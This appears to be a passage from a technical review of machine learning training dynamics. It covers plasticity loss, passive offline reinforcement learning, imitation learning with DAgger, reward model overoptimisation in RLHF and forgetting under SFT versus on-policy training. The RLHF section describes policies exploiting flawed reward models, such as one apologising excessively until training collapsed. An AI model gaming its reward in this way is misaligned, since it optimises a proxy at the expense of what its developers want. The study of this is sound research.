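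Because the cause is unknown, researchers mostly choose remedies that target these symptoms. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2026) showing that a stronger penalty on large weights can make language models more adaptable, but with a higher pretraining loss. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 reset selected units or individual weights. Researchers don't yet know whether they would correct the changes in the attention heads.

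These experiments used next-token prediction, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning reduces a language model's plasticity. The predicted onset for a billion-parameter model corresponds to about 3.4 million updates, whereas the runs by Tian and colleagues described earlier had only 4,096. But reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already had long pretraining, and its updates may cause different damage. One could test this by teaching a new language to copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning and comparing how quickly they learn.

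## What goes wrong when the data are frozen

Many of the difficulties so far arise because a learner's updates change its data. Offline training avoids this by keeping the data fixed, and people also use it where trial and error would be too expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and healthcare. But freezing the data also removes feedback that corrects the learner's mistakes.

### Two agents, one agent's experience

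Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent played the game and learned from its own experience with a version of deep Q-learning. The passive agent had the same kind of network with different initial weights. It trained on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, but it played only when the researchers tested it.

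The passive agent usually did much worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the states in the data, on average across 57 games. Their networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent normally chose, but their values for other actions differed more. The data contain little information about those other actions, so the passive network's estimates of their values are unreliable, and the agent picks whichever action has the highest estimate.

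Both agents trained on the same changing data, so the change itself can't explain the gap. Ostrovski and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Bootstrapping.** In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent's network increasingly overestimated some actions. When the researchers replaced its bootstrapped targets with the active agent's, its values were no longer higher than the active agent's, but it still failed in all but the easiest games.
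- **Exploration.** The active agent sometimes acts at random. When it did so more often, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's, presumably because the data covered more actions. Randomness in the game itself made little difference.
- **Replay size.** A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. Earlier offline experiments had succeeded with all 200 million steps of a training run, so a big enough data set may still work.
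- **Too little training.** Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.

In another version of the experiment, an agent was copied partway through training. The original kept playing but stopped learning, while the copy trained on the original's play. The copy therefore started with the same weights as the original and learned from data that its own initial policy had produced. Its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

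This happened even when the copy learned by ordinary regression on the returns that the original actually received, which is supervised learning on a fixed distribution. By the standard of supervised learning, the regression succeeded, since the copy predicted the returns of common actions well. But the copy's errors on rare actions were large enough to ruin its play once it used those predictions to choose actions.

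When 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and with an equal mix the gap disappeared. It also disappeared when the passive agent used the active agent's network and trained only the last layer, which suggests that the problem is how a flexible network generalises to rare actions. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. Their evidence comes from agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value, so it may not apply to learners that imitate the data.

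### Corrective feedback

An agent that acts on an overestimate soon receives data that correct it. Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 0.5, but the agent estimates their values as 1 and 1.2. It tries the worse action, receives 0.5 and moves its estimate halfway towards that, to 0.85. From then on it prefers the better action. A passive learner whose data contain only the better action keeps its estimate of 1.2 for the worse one, and will choose the worse action every time when deployed.

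Corrective feedback works less well for underestimates than for overestimates, because an agent doesn't try an action it wrongly believes to be bad unless it explores.

Offline methods try to do without this feedback by limiting the agent's reliance on estimates that the data don't support. Some keep the policy close to the actions in the data, and others lower the estimated values of rare actions. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from the estimate for the missing action would lower it to 0.9, so the agent would choose correctly. The same penalty would make the agent reject a missing action that was actually worth 1.2. Ostrovski and colleagues note that the guarantees for such methods mostly cover tables and linear models, not neural networks.

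Fresh data don't always provide corrective feedback either. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) illustrates this with a tree of seven states, in which an agent learns by bootstrapping. The states at the ends of the tree make up little of the training data, and the network shares parameters between states, so errors at the ends persist. Those errors enter the targets for earlier states, so when the agent tries an overvalued action there, it gets another wrong target instead of the true value.

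Updating the states in order from the ends back to the start solves this example. In larger tasks, a method called DisCor gives less weight to experience whose targets are probably wrong. On six robot manipulation tasks, it raised success rates by about 50 per cent on average over the same algorithm without the weights. So corrective feedback requires both that the agent act on its estimates and that the resulting targets be accurate.

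### Imitation

Imitation learning avoids value estimates, usually through ordinary supervised learning on an expert's recorded states and actions. But the records cover only the states the expert visited, and a single mistake can take the learner to a state outside them.

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps as long as it stays on the expert's path, and a task lasts 100 steps. If every mistake costs just one step, it loses one step on average. If instead it never recovers from a mistake, it loses every step from the first mistake on. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$, so the average loss is

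$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big)\approx 37$$

In a 10-step task, the same imitator would lose only about 0.53 steps, so making the task ten times longer makes the loss about 70 times larger.

Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound in 2010. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's average error rate on the expert's states, $T$ the number of steps, and 1 the highest possible cost of a step. The chance that the imitator has left the expert's path by any given step is at most $T\varepsilon$, and there are $T$ steps on which this can cost something, so

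$$J(\text{imitator})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound allows a loss of all 100 steps. If the learner had the same error rate on the states that it visits itself, and each mistake cost only one step, the extra cost would be just $T\varepsilon$.

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the data missing from the expert's demonstrations. The learner first trains on the demonstrations, then performs the task itself. The expert provides the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This repeats for many rounds. If the learner drifts towards the edge of a road, for example, the expert's labels show how to steer back.

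The data in each round depend on the current policy, so the proof that DAgger works relies on no-regret algorithms, as do Farina and Perdomo's results on retraining. With enough rounds, the best policy's extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error rate any single policy in the learner's class could achieve on the collected data, and $u$ is the most one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, the loss in the example is at most five steps. If the mistake sends the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, so a fixed set of demonstrations isn't enough.

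Language models face the same mismatch. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to continue text from a demonstration, but in use it has to continue its own text. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) describes on-policy distillation, a remedy that works much like DAgger. The student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model provides next-token probabilities at every point in it, so the student learns what to do after its own mistakes.

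### Reward models that the policy outruns

The data used to train a reward model can also be frozen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is usually modelled as $\sigma(R(a)-R(b))$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so people should prefer a response that scores one point higher 73 per cent of the time. A language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. The compared responses usually come from the language model's initial version and may be quite different from those it writes later.

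In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences of freezing the data. Since human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and had it label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a language model against each one. The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

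They describe the gold score in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the current and initial policies:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on factors such as the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If the law holds that far, the gold score returns to its initial level when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large as it was there.

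Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score achievable at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold score also fell with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, samples many responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Selection alone can therefore cause overoptimisation. Noise is part of the explanation. Suppose the reward model's errors were independent of the true reward, and both were normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, only half of any increase in the reward model's score would be an increase in the true reward. But the true reward would still rise,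 so noise of this kind can't explain the fall.

A reward model that is accurate on old responses can be badly wrong about new ones. Suppose people prefer answers of about 200 words, and the initial language model writes between 50 and 150. A reward model whose score is a linear function of length will learn to give longer answers higher scores. It will rank all the old responses correctly, but it will also score a 10,000-word answer above a 200-word one.

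*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the initial policy's responses is generally not the best fit to a later policy's, even with unlimited data. The paper corrects for this by retraining the reward model at intervals as the policy changes, with each old comparison weighted by the product of its two responses' probability ratios. Each ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the initial one, so if both responses have become twice as likely, the comparison counts four times as much.

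Ackermann and colleagues report better results than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks, without any new labels. But the weights can only emphasise comparisons that already exist. If the initial model never wrote more than 150 words, no weighting can reveal that people dislike very long answers. The weights also become noisy as the policy moves away from the initial model, just as weights for old rollouts do.

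*Direct alignment* methods, which train a language model directly on the comparisons, have the same problem even though they use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law of Gao and colleagues also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

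Developers can instead collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that this makes the reward model's training data depend on the policy, so the feedback loop returns. It proposes a penalty on how strongly the reward model's parameters respond to retraining. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often takes the reward model as given, without examining how far from the initial policy its comparisons can support optimisation. Developers would need to know that distance to choose between collecting more labels and stopping earlier.

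### Does on-policy training forget less?

Training on a fixed data set can also damage skills that the data don't cover. A large loss of old abilities when a model learns something new is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They also trained a robot policy to pick up a can. For each method, they tried many training settings to find the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar performance on the new task only by losing some of them.

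Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found the same pattern. They ran SFT on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is a gain.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
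| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Later work reports similar differences. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot policies on a sequence of tasks and saw little forgetting with reinforcement learning but a lot with SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits, but that the model learned the new task more slowly.

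Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far the model moves. Many policies can solve a new task, and they argue that on-policy training tends to find one close to the original. Suppose a model is shown a digit and must answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Shown an even digit, the model answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2 and an odd digit otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers raises the first two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, at a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original model. If a fixed data set always labels even digits "8", matching it gives a divergence of 1.61, although both policies are always correct.

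In a small network that had also learned to recognise clothing, the KL divergence on the digit task predicted almost all the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing ($R^2=0.96$). The relationship was weaker in the language models ($R^2=0.71$). When the small network was trained with SFT on the correct labels closest to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that, at least in this network, the choice of labels matters more than the training algorithm.

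Other experiments also suggest that forgetting depends on the source of the data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that REINFORCE caused little forgetting even when it used only successes, while an offline method that also used failures behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO mostly didn't need a KL penalty to avoid forgetting. They also ran SFT on the model's own correct responses. Forgetting was severe when the initial model generated all the responses, but there was little or none when the current model generated new ones at the start of each pass through the data.

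The severe forgetting is hard to reconcile with the KL explanation, because training on correct responses from the initial model should keep it closest to its original behaviour. The model may have overfitted a limited sample of these responses. Chen and colleagues also report that KL divergence doesn't always predict forgetting in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one data set but often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task.

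Theory offers other explanations, but in simplified settings. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows for a linear softmax model that correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if the model also learns their style. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that SFT on new data alone loses the old behaviour, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty retains it. But its reinforcement learning target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so part of the advantage comes from the objective. SFT also retains the old behaviour, with weight $\lambda$ in the best fit, if a fraction $\lambda$ of its data comes from old tasks.

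*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes the model's own responses into later supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In its hardest test, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 with plain SFT and 0.65 with 10 per cent replay. However, replaying low-scoring responses did worse than ordinary replay, so it isn't enough for the data to be the model's own.

Joshi and colleagues object that much of the reported forgetting comes from badly chosen training settings. On a tool-use task, SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower than with the most aggressive settings, but retained 9.27 points more of the old abilities. When they revisited the Llama model's 38.5-point drop in the table using different settings, SFT matched GRPO on general knowledge with essentially no forgetting.

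Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, in a test that used the initial model's own responses. It reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, which gives the model more updates in the same number of passes. Joshi and colleagues' objection is harder to apply to *RL's Razor*, which already compared many settings, although for a smaller model. *RL's Razor* found the largest gap in mathematics, which Joshi and colleagues didn't use as a new task.

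Their main comparison is with self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that can see the correct demonstration. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old abilities. On science questions, SFT gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old abilities, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar-exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When losses were limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3.

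Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but aggressive settings made it forget too. On-policy data therefore seem helpful for avoiding forgetting, but neither necessary nor sufficient. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning in only one setting, so it is unclear how often careful tuning would close the gap between the two methods.
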